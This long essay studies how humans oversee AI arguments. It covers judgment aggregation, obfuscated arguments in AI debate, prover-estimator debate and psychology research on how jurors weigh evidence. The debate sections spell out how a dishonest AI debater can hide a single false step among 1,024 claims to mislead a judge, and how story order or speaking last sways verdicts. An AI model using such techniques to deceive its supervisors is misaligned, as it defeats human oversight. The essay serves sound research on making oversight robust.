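| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the two issues and applies the law to the results, and not liable if it votes on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. They argued in an earlier article that neither way of voting is always superior, and that a court should choose deliberately between them when the paradox arises. The philosopher Philip Pettit described the same problem in other groups and called it the discursive dilemma. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces a branch of theory to these two sources.

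The gap can be much wider with more steps. Suppose twenty people judge an argument with twenty steps, and each rejects just one step, with no two rejecting the same one. Then 95% of them accept any given step, but nobody thinks the argument works.

Neither method is always better. Suppose three judges are each right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises reaches the correct conclusion 61% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so only 49% of the time. But if one premise is false, the court accepts the false conclusion 17% of the time when it votes on the premises and 11% when it votes on the conclusion. Someone supervising a powerful AI system may worry more about accepting a false conclusion than rejecting a true one, and would then have a reason to ask people about the conclusion as well as the steps.

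List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. When propositions are connected, as in the court's case, no procedure can turn every combination of consistent individual views into a consistent set of group views while meeting two requirements. The first is that it treats all members equally. The second is that the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition. Isolated step judging comes close to imposing the second requirement, since whoever combines the verdicts on a step looks only at verdicts on that step.

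*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting avoids the paradox if the members can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three judges can't line up this way because Judge X would have to stand in the middle to fit the votes on contract and breach, but at one end to fit the vote on liability.

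If each step goes to different people, as in Ought's claim trees, nobody forms a view about the conclusion. The supervisor sees only the first two figures in the bottom row of the table and cannot tell that most of the judges would have rejected the conclusion.

### An error that neither debater can find

Nobody in the examples so far was trying to exploit the gap between the steps and the conclusion, but a dishonest debater can do so with an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano came across such arguments while running debates between people, and could construct one for every physics problem they were studying.

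An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a bridge has failed a load test, so both debaters know it is unsafe, but Alice has to argue that it is safe. She picks a relevant fact that neither of them can find out, such as which of two mills made the steel, and makes two claims:

- The steel came from the northern mill.
- If the steel came from the northern mill, the bridge is safe.

If the steel came from the southern mill, the first claim is false, and logicians would count the second as true. If the steel came from the northern mill, the second claim is false, because the bridge isn't safe. So Alice has made exactly one error, but Bob can't tell which claim is wrong. If he thinks the two mills are equally likely, he can do no better than give each claim a 50% chance of being true.

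Alice can then make the error even harder to find. Barnes and Christiano give a method in formal logic for defending any claim A. Alice picks another statement, B, that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is true, so are both of these. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. Repeating the method replaces every claim with two, without adding an error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and one of them is false.

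A judge who checks one of these claims at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time. If the judge multiplies the probabilities as if the errors were independent, the chance that every step is correct comes out at 37%. The real chance is zero, because exactly one step in this case must be wrong. Checking 100 claims at random would find the error about 10% of the time, and the judge would need to check about 973 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

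Real obfuscated arguments are less tidy. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that an honest person would make, and that is probably true if the debater's answer is right but only about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, doing this many times gives the debater many false assumptions, from which it is easy to derive a false answer.

### Why honest arguments can look the same

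Bob is right that Alice must have made a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain an error, and another who says it probably contains one but can't say where.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Computers can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The honest debater cites a test for primality and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that some step in the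 proof of the test must be wrong, without saying which.

They didn't think that this example would defeat debate. The honest side could point out that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number, so if nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that there isn't one. The honest side had no such reply in their physics examples. Obfuscated arguments are hard to recognize by their length and dependence on every step, because honest arguments can be long too. Two of the honest arguments already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. An argument that does not reflect how the debater reached the answer may also be honest. Honest experts often reach answers using concepts and instincts that a layperson doesn't have, and must then construct a longer argument that the layperson can follow.

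One reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the natural next step but worried that the expert's reasons might be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to prove it to a judge.

If the judge can't distinguish the two cases, recursive debate loses much of its theoretical advantage. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA, where one side writes out a complete proof and the judge checks it using some random choices. The debaters might then as well write out their whole arguments and have a model trained to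 imitate a human check every line.

This would not rule out every long argument. Barnes and Christiano noted that checking steps picked at random would still be enough if an argument was robust, meaning that it could be wrong only if many of its steps were wrong. Convergent evidence can be robust in this way, unlike a chain of steps, and the main attempt to deal with obfuscated arguments relies on that difference.

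### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed that Bob should no longer have to find the error. He only has to say how likely it is to be in each place, and Alice has to show that he is wrong. In the corrected version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) published as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debate goes as follows:

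1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average when Bob thinks her answer is likely.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
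4. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the claim with the one that his new figures imply. If the new figure is different in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in proportion. If she said "about right", she gets nothing.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges the claim directly, and the rules compare Bob's probability with the human's answer.

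Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so he does best if his figures are accurate and consistent. Alice gains only by finding errors or inconsistencies in them.

Suppose Alice has split a false claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice can pick one and say his figure is too low. She gains 25 points if the subclaim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 75 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" is no better. The obfuscation that stopped Bob from finding the error also stops Alice from showing that his doubts are misplaced. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program that puts all its logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be confident that it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

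Now suppose Alice is honest and the correct answer is yes, but Bob gives it only a 20% chance. Alice says this is too low and offers three true subclaims, any two of which would establish the answer. If Bob admits that all three are true, his new figures imply 100%, and Alice is paid for a gap of 80 points. To stay consistent with 20%, he must give at least an 80% chance to two or more of the subclaims being false. He must then give at least one of them a 53% chance or more of being false, and Alice pursues that one. Bob can continue this way for a while, but he is eventually caught when he changes his story or when the human rules. The stakes grow each round so that this payment outweighs anything Alice lost earlier.

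The proof that Bob can protect himself against a lying Alice is less direct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob always has a strategy whose probabilities Alice can't tell from the truth, on average over many questions. The strategy takes only moderately more computation than Alice uses. They build it by repeatedly correcting any error that Alice could exploit. But those corrections require knowing the true answers, so nobody could make them in practice. The proof establishes only that a good strategy exists, and training would have to find it some other way. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion billion for twenty.

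The proof also assumes that Bob is roughly as capable as Alice. When a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't, Irving replied that two copies of the same model, or very similar ones, should not be able to hide things from each other if Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context. The guarantee would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model than Bob.

### What the stability condition excludes

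Alice's honest strategy worked because her argument could survive the loss of one subclaim. If her argument is instead a chain of twenty true steps, Bob can give each step a 96% chance of being right and claim that no two are ever wrong together. The chance of an error somewhere is 20 × 4%, or 80%, which fits his initial claim that the answer has a 20% chance of being right. Bob is lying about the answer by 80 points, but he is off by only 4 points on any step Alice might choose. If she splits that step into another twenty, he can reduce the error to 0.2 points per step.

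Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a condition they call ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. For Alice's three subclaims, ρ is 1.5, and for a chain of twenty steps it is 20. ρ is the same quantity as the sensitivity in the later protocol by Li and colleagues, where Bob picks the subclaim and only has to understand the argument's structure to choose well. In both protocols, the number of debates needed over d rounds grows like ρ^d. For three rounds, ρ^d is about 3 for Alice's argument and 8,000 for the chain.

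The original 2025 version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined the project later found the mistake. They changed the definition to use the probability of each subclaim on its own, while leaving Bob free to link the errors however he likes.

Alice loses if she has only a fragile argument for a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since their protocol cannot distinguish a fragile true argument from an obfuscated false one. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it should not change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to tell good long arguments from bad ones, and rejecting both had always been a safe option.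 Barnes added that the new protocol did not solve their original examples and that it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed with this assessment.

How much this matters depends on whether honest debaters can usually find a stable argument. Barnes thought the people in the earlier debates could plausibly have done better with more independent lines of evidence. In a debate about code, Alice might provide many tests, so Bob could doubt any one of them and still think the program probably works. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable version exists whenever each claim a human has to judge has enough independent evidence. For example, if three independent pieces of evidence are each 90% reliable, at least two of them will be right 97% of the time. If all three come from the same source, the figure may stay at 90%. So a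 person still has to judge whether the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving were not sure people can do this even with three pieces.

Mathematical proofs are chains, but a computer can check them if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest doing this for the mathematical parts of an argument and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. That still leaves long informal chains, such as a plan in which each stage depends on the one before. For some questions, it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence. Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving at UK AISI, gave the example of a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters have seen the textbook's proof, but the judge hasn't. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about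 which proof a textbook would naturally use.

### Attempts to test the protocol

No one appears to have run a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants. AISI listed such a trial as an open problem in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda that followed the 2025 proposal. It also asked for experiments on how much small changes in people's answers alter the result of an oversight method, which would help show whether real arguments are stable. A year later, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described practical training experiments as an open question.

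Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol in *When Debate Fails*, using language models in both roles and larger models in place of the human. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behavior hardly changed during training. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

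Guan and Hou concluded that the failure was structural and not just a matter of scale, because rewards that favor honesty in theory may not teach it in practice. The warning is fair, since the proof doesn't show how Bob finds his strategy. But their experiment can't distinguish a structural failure from the weakness of the models, which were all tiny by 2026 standards and couldn't split a claim sensibly. The debates were also too shallow for obfuscation to arise, and Guan and Hou didn't measure it.

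## How people weigh a body of evidence

In the theory of debate, a judge's verdict on a small claim depends only on that claim. Psychologists who study jurors have found that people who hear a whole case usually turn the evidence into a story, and their opinion of each piece of evidence then shifts to fit their conclusion. People who have to state an opinion after each item reason differently and make different mistakes.

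### Jurors turn evidence into a story

Jurors in a criminal trial hear testimony out of order, from witnesses who each saw only part of what happened. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) proposes that jurors cope by building a story. In this "story model", they combine the testimony with what they know about the world, and link the events by causes and people's goals. They then learn from the judge what each verdict requires and choose the one that best fits their story. The model's main claim is that jurors base their decision on the story and not on the original evidence.

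According to *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (Hastie and Pennington, 1996), jurors are more likely to accept a story that covers most of the evidence and is consistent, plausible and complete. They are more confident in it if no rival story is also coherent. A story that includes a motive and a plan is more complete than the same story without them, but it can't be more probable, because more things have to be true. A juror might trust an account more with each added step, while someone who multiplied probabilities would trust it less. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington warn that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and the strength of each inference, which are the things a judge of isolated steps has to assess.

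Some of the evidence for the story model comes from interviews. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, asked people from jury pools to decide a murder case. People who chose different verdicts had different stories about what happened but understood the legal definitions in much the same way. According to a science column from Alaska's Geophysical Institute, 45% of the events these mock jurors mentioned had never come up in the trial. In a later memory test, mock jurors were more likely to say they recognized sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including sentences they had not heard.

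Interviews can't show that the story produces the verdict, because people might decide first and make up a story afterwards. So Pennington and Hastie varied how easy it was to build each side's story. They played 130 students a recording of 100 sentences of evidence from a real murder trial, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defense, which argued self-defense. Every student heard the same sentences, with the prosecution's first, but each side's evidence came either in the order of the original events (story order) or in the order of the trial testimony (witness order). The table gives the percentage of students who chose "guilty".

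| | Defense in story order | Defense in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

With only about 32 students in each group, these percentages are rough, but the gap between 78% and 31% is too large to attribute to chance. Story order helped whichever side used it, regardless of how the other side's evidence was arranged. Students were most confident when both sides used story order, which fits the model less well, since under the model a second good story should have made them less sure.

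A debater could also gain by giving the judge a story early. Hastie (1999), in *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments*, reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors voted to convict after an opening statement that prepared them for the prosecution's story, and 40% after one that prepared them for the defense's. In another, a weak defense story did no better than no story. Conviction rates were 48–54% with the weak story and 42–45% without it, a difference that could be chance. An honest debater with only a weak story might do better to attack the other side's account without offering an alternative.

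The same testimony can also support different stories for different people. Hastie and Pennington suggest that this is partly why Black and white Americans reacted so differently to O.J. Simpson's acquittal. They thought that one defense story, that a racist detective had planted blood, would be more plausible to Black Americans, who knew of more cases of police misconduct. Hastie and Pennington could not test this explanation, but it gives a reason to expect jurors with different backgrounds to make different mistakes, as a diverse jury needs them to.

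### Ratings move to fit the verdict

If jurors judge a case as a whole, their opinions of its parts may not be independent. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested this with an invented lawsuit. A software company, Quest, sues an investor, Jack Smith, who posted a warning about it online shortly before it went bankrupt. The two sides disagree about six points, including whether Smith's message was true, whether it caused the bankruptcy, what his motives were, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

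Before the students heard of Quest, they rated a similar argument on each point separately, from −5 to 5. Most of the questions were about unrelated companies and people. The students then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. Holyoak and Simon analyzed the answers of 48 students, leaving out six who changed their minds partway through. They converted the ratings so that positive numbers favored Quest.

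| | Before reading the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by students who sided with Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Average rating by students who sided with Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |
| Significant positive correlations among the six points and the verdict, out of 21 | 2 | 20 |

The students split almost evenly on the case, with 26 siding with Quest and 22 with Smith, yet three-quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. At first, students who thought the internet was like a newspaper were slightly more likely to think it was like a telephone system too. By the end, students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other, with a correlation of −0.65. Holyoak and Simon call this movement of a person's views toward agreement with each other a coherence shift.

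Some of this could be ordinary reasoning, since a student who finds most of Quest's arguments convincing should side with Quest. So Holyoak and Simon gave 64 other students one of two versions of the case. When Smith had a history of harming companies, 78% sided with Quest, compared with 28% when he had a history of constructive criticism. Smith's record also affected whether students believed that his message was true, that it caused the bankruptcy and that he had broken a company rule.

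These changes may be partly reasonable, because a bad record is a fair reason to doubt what Smith says. A better test is whether his character affected opinions unrelated to him, such as whether to regulate the internet or compare it to a newspaper. Those opinions moved in the same direction, but too little to rule out chance. Holyoak and Simon compared several statistical models and found that the results fit a model in which Smith's character influenced other opinions through the verdict better than one in which his credibility had a direct effect. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people's ratings come to agree with one another, but weaker evidence that an irrelevant fact can cause this.

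The students also misremembered their earlier opinions. About half an hour after the first ratings, Holyoak and Simon asked them to reproduce those ratings from memory. Students who had sided with Smith remembered an average of −0.81, but their actual average had been −0.34. Those who had sided with Quest remembered 0.16 instead of −0.10. So a supervisor can't recover a local judgment by asking people afterward what they thought of a claim before they heard the rest.

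People adjust their ratings even before they know they will have to decide a case, which suggests that they aren't only justifying a decision they have already made. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) told 125 students to memorize the Quest arguments, without mentioning a verdict. The students then rated the arguments before learning that they would have to decide the case. By then, 18 of the 21 correlations were significantly positive, compared with 2 beforehand. In another experiment, ratings shifted just as much among students who expected to hear more about the case, or to explain it to someone else, as among those who expected to judge it. A control group of 25 students answered the isolated questions twice without reading the case, and their ratings did not shift.

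Anyone who reads a whole argument and then rates its steps may therefore be repeating one overall opinion in each rating. If a supervisor combines those ratings as if they were independent, the result will look much more certain than it is. Labelers in process supervision may have this problem because they see the earlier steps, although a step in a mathematics problem leaves less room for interpretation than Smith's motives. Ought's isolated judges avoid it. They are like the students who had not yet read the case, whose ratings on different points were almost unrelated.

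But isolation also prevents people from making sensible corrections. If three thermometers read 20°C and a fourth reads 35°C, the first three are a good reason to doubt the fourth, but someone who sees only the fourth wouldn't know that. Simon and Read (2023) argue in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* that reasoning toward coherence is mostly useful, but goes wrong when something false, irrelevant or overweighted has too much influence on the rest. A debater who wanted to mislead a holistic judge would look for a point like that, such as a vivid detail about someone's character.

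### Updating after every item

The story model describes people who decide after hearing all the evidence. In experiments from 1992, Pennington and Hastie asked some mock jurors for a judgment after each block of evidence. Those judgments fit a process called anchoring and adjustment instead of the story model. In this process, people start from their current opinion and move it up or down with each new item.

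Hogarth and Einhorn described such a process in their belief-adjustment model, also published in 1992:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

S_k is how strongly someone believes a claim after k items of evidence, from 0 to 1, and S_{k−1} is how strongly they believed it before the latest item. They give the latest item a score, s(x_k), and compare it with a reference point, R. The weight they give the difference between s(x_k) and R is w_k. When people treat evidence as counting for or against a claim, R is 0, and scores are positive for favorable items and negative for unfavorable ones.

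The weight people give a new piece of evidence depends on what they already believe. As Ibrahim and Shehata explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, the more strongly people believe something, the more they lower their belief after negative evidence and the less they raise it after positive evidence. In a simple version, where S_{k−1} is the strength of the belief before the new evidence, the weight is S_{k−1} for negative evidence and 1 − S_{k−1} for positive evidence.

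Suppose that a judge starts at 0.5 and hears one item that scores +0.5 and one that scores −0.5:

- If the positive item comes first, its weight is 0.5, so belief rises by 0.25 to 0.75. The negative item then has a weight of 0.75, so belief falls by 0.375 and ends at 0.375.
- If the negative item comes first, belief falls by 0.25 to 0.25. The positive item then has a weight of 0.75, so belief rises by 0.375 and ends at 0.625.

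After hearing the same two items, the judge doubts the claim if the opposing item came last and favors it if the supporting item came last. Psychologists call this a recency effect, because the latest item counts for more. Under Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability, equally strong items on opposite sides would cancel out and leave the judge at 0.5 in either order.

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished this step-by-step mode from an end-of-sequence mode, in which people score the whole body of evidence together and adjust their opinion once. If a judge scores the two items together and they cancel out, belief stays at 0.5. But Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that when people judged short, simple evidence at the end, the earliest items would count for more. In complex tasks such as trials, they expected people to save effort by updating as they went, so the latest items would count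 most even if nobody asked for an opinion until the end.

### Who speaks last

*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025, Cognitive Science Society annual conference) compared judging evidence piece by piece with judging it in sets. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a case loosely based on Sally Clark's, with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defense. Half saw the prosecution's evidence last, and half saw the defense's last. Some gave a probability of guilt after every piece, and others after each set of four.

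Order mattered for people who responded after every piece of evidence. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defense did, and their verdicts also favored the side that came last. Qiao and Lagnado found no significant effect of order among people who judged each set of evidence as a whole. In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all together. The corresponding averages were 61% and 55%, a difference that could be due to chance.

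These results go against Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks, although eight pieces of evidence may not have been enough to make people update after each piece. The order effect was also much smaller than the simple version of their formula would give. With four items at +0.5 and four at −0.5, a judge who started at 0.5 would finish at 0.94 if the positive items came last, or 0.06 if the negative items did. The formula allows smaller weights, so the small effect doesn't refute the model, but the example with two items shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much order affects real people's judgments.

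Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. From the answers, they calculated what each person should have concluded under Bayes' rule. People who responded after every piece came close to these figures. People who judged whole sets were further off when the defense came last, averaging 50% where their own answers implied 63%. Yet only the people who responded after every piece reached conclusions that depended on the order. Bayes' rule gives the same conclusion in either order if each item's strength stays the same, so either the order changed how strong people thought the evidence was, or small errors added up.

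Order had a large effect on Pennington and Hastie's students, who gave their verdicts at the end, but little effect on Qiao and Lagnado's participants who judged whole sets, because the two studies rearranged different things. Pennington and Hastie made each side's story easier or harder to follow, while Qiao and Lagnado changed only which side came last. People who judge a case as a whole seem to be less sensitive to which side comes last but very sensitive to how well each side tells its story.

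Qiao and Lagnado note that Pennington and Hastie grouped evidence by issue in their 1992 experiments when they wanted to make a story hard to build. A claim tree also groups evidence by issue. This might protect judges from a misleading story, but it may also make it harder for them to build any story, which is how they usually make sense of a case.

In an experiment on updating beliefs, Sarnoff found that order affected only a quarter to a third of participants, mostly because they overreacted to a recent signal that contradicted their existing beliefs. But participants in general reached more extreme conclusions when they updated step by step than when they saw a summary of the same information. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) found significant recency effects even after training people to understand the task and assess the evidence (*Order effects in belief updating with consistent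 and inconsistent evidence*). Asking a debate judge for a running score could make the choice of who speaks last matter more.

### Judging arguments by their conclusions

People's prior beliefs also affect how they judge arguments. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role*, studied arguments like those people post on social media. They measured participants' beliefs about eight claims, then asked them to rate good and bad arguments about such claims. The good arguments contained evidence that strongly supported the conclusion. Ratings depended more on whether participants already believed the claim than on whether the argument was good.

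Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, also found that people judge an argument to be sounder when they believe its claim. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, asked 840 British adults to rate arguments about immigration, and those who felt favorably toward immigrants gave higher ratings to pro-immigration arguments. Language models may be no more neutral, since Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that they also confuse agreement with quality.

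People may still be able to tell good arguments from bad ones. Deans-Browne and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, again found that participants preferred arguments that matched their beliefs. But participants also rated good arguments above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones above appeals to authority. In an earlier analysis, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. That result depended on the statistical method, so it is only weak evidence that strong opinions and careful reading can go together.

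People are sometimes right to judge an argument by its conclusion. Someone who has good reason to think that a bridge is unsafe should doubt a proof that it is safe, even if they can't find the error in the proof's 1,024 steps. This kind of belief bias is a defense against obfuscated arguments, and a judge who sees only one step can't use it. But it is only as reliable as the judge's prior beliefs. The honest debater starts at a disadvantage when the true answer is surprising, which is also when a supervisor most needs help.

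Judging a step in isolation removes some of this bias if the judge can't tell which conclusion the step supports. A judge who doesn't know that a statistic comes from an argument about immigration has no side to favor. But people can often guess the conclusion, and they may have strong opinions about the step itself.

### The case for people as judges of other people's arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave a more hopeful account in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), proposing that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Someone making an argument wants to persuade, so it makes sense for them to look for reasons on their own side and stop at the first one that seems good enough. But a listener could lose out by believing something false or rejecting something true, so they should be more careful. If Mercier and Sperber are right, a judge listening to two partisan debaters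 is using reasoning for what it does best, and experiments on people thinking alone make human judgment look worse than it is.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson, Mercier and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge their own arguments more critically when they think someone else made them. Participants answered reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. They then evaluated what they thought were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one was their own. Among participants who didn't notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so they were being more discerning, not just more hostile.

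In *Arguments, More than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier had people solve problems with a demonstrably correct solution, then gave them arguments against their answers. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one. People who were very sure of their answer were as likely to switch as people who were unsure.

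Debate depends on this pattern, which conflicts less with the research on belief bias than it seems to. In a logic puzzle, a good argument lets listeners check the answer for themselves. An argument about immigration policy usually doesn't, so listeners have to rely on what they already think. A judge who has to divide 49 by 7 can check the answer, but one who has to decide whether a social science paper chose a fair statistical test may have to rely more on what they already think. The arguments in these experiments were also written by people with no training in persuasion, whereas debate would train AI systems to persuade the judge. The experiments don't show whether people would remain discerning when judging arguments from such systems.

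### What mock jurors and students can show

The students in Pennington and Hastie's experiment listened alone to a short recording, and their verdicts didn't affect a real defendant. Real jurors may listen for days and then have to persuade one another. Because the evidence was otherwise the same, such experiments can show that story order changes verdicts, but not how much it would change them in a real trial. Holyoak and Simon deliberately wrote an ambiguous case, and a one-sided case would leave less room for ratings to move.

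Hastie and Pennington found that almost everyone they studied from representative samples of people called for jury duty built stories from the evidence, so the habit is not limited to students. They had not, however, studied cases that provoke prejudice or strong emotion. They also observed four trial judges, who built stories too but spent more time than jurors on the credibility of witnesses and the strength of inferences. Experience may therefore help people attend to what they need to notice in a recursive debate, but four judges are too few to establish this.

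The order of information can affect experts too. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that order influenced how experienced tax professionals judged ambiguous tax questions, while their clients' preferences did not. Inexperienced professionals were swayed by client preferences but not by order. A company that hired experts to supervise AI systems might therefore reduce one bias but introduce another.

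A greater limitation for oversight is that neither the murder case nor the Quest lawsuit had a known correct verdict. When the order of the same evidence changes people's verdicts, at least some of them must be wrong, but the experiments can't show which ones. Testing whether people who judge item by item are right more often than people who judge the whole also requires questions with known answers.

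## When splitting a human judgment into parts helps or hurts

On questions about quantities with known answers, such as how many car accidents happen in a year, people who break the question into parts sometimes do far better than people who guess directly. Job interviewers also tend to predict performance better when they score several traits separately. So judging a case as a whole may be natural and still be worse. But splitting a judgment can multiply people's errors, and it can change how likely something seems even when the facts stay the same.

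### Three procedures called decomposition

Suppose a foundation has to decide whether to fund a research proposal. It could split the decision in any of these ways:

- One reviewer rates the proposal's importance, methods and budget, and then gives an overall verdict.
- One reviewer rates the same three aspects, and a formula turns the ratings into a verdict.
- Three reviewers each see and rate only one aspect, and the foundation combines their ratings.

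Researchers use the word "decomposition" whether one reviewer judges the parts and then gives an overall verdict, a formula combines one reviewer's judgments of the parts, or separate reviewers each judge a part. A reviewer who gives the overall verdict can allow for overlap between the parts, but a formula or a set of separate reviewers can't. Ought's claim trees divide the parts among different people, while process supervision is closer to one reviewer with a formula. Most of the evidence that decomposition helps comes from studies in which one person judged all the parts.

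### Estimating very large numbers

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) uses the example of a new magazine about exotic animals to explain why breaking up a question might help. Most people would say they have no idea how many copies it would sell in a year, but they would probably agree that it would sell more than 1,000 and fewer than 100 million, so they know more than they think.

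MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, to estimate ten quantities. Some people estimated each quantity directly. Others estimated several components, which a formula multiplied together. To estimate the number of car accidents, for instance, someone might guess how many cars there are and how often each one crashes. They measured accuracy by an error ratio, which is 1 for a perfect answer and 10 for an answer ten times too high or too low.

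| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
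| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.24 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates for five of the six largest numbers, although the gains for shoes and pants could be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Decomposition made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller numbers, and almost ten times worse for immigrants from Argentina.

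The estimates got worse because errors multiply. If two components are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Decomposition therefore helps only if people can estimate the parts better than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. The question about immigrants did not meet both conditions. People disagreed as much about each component as about the answer, and their median estimate of one component, the US population, was wrong by a factor of almost two.

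MacGregor and Armstrong found the same pattern when they reanalyzed a 1988 experiment. Decomposition reduced the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 on six questions with very large, uncertain answers, but raised it from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 on five questions with smaller answers that people largely agreed about.

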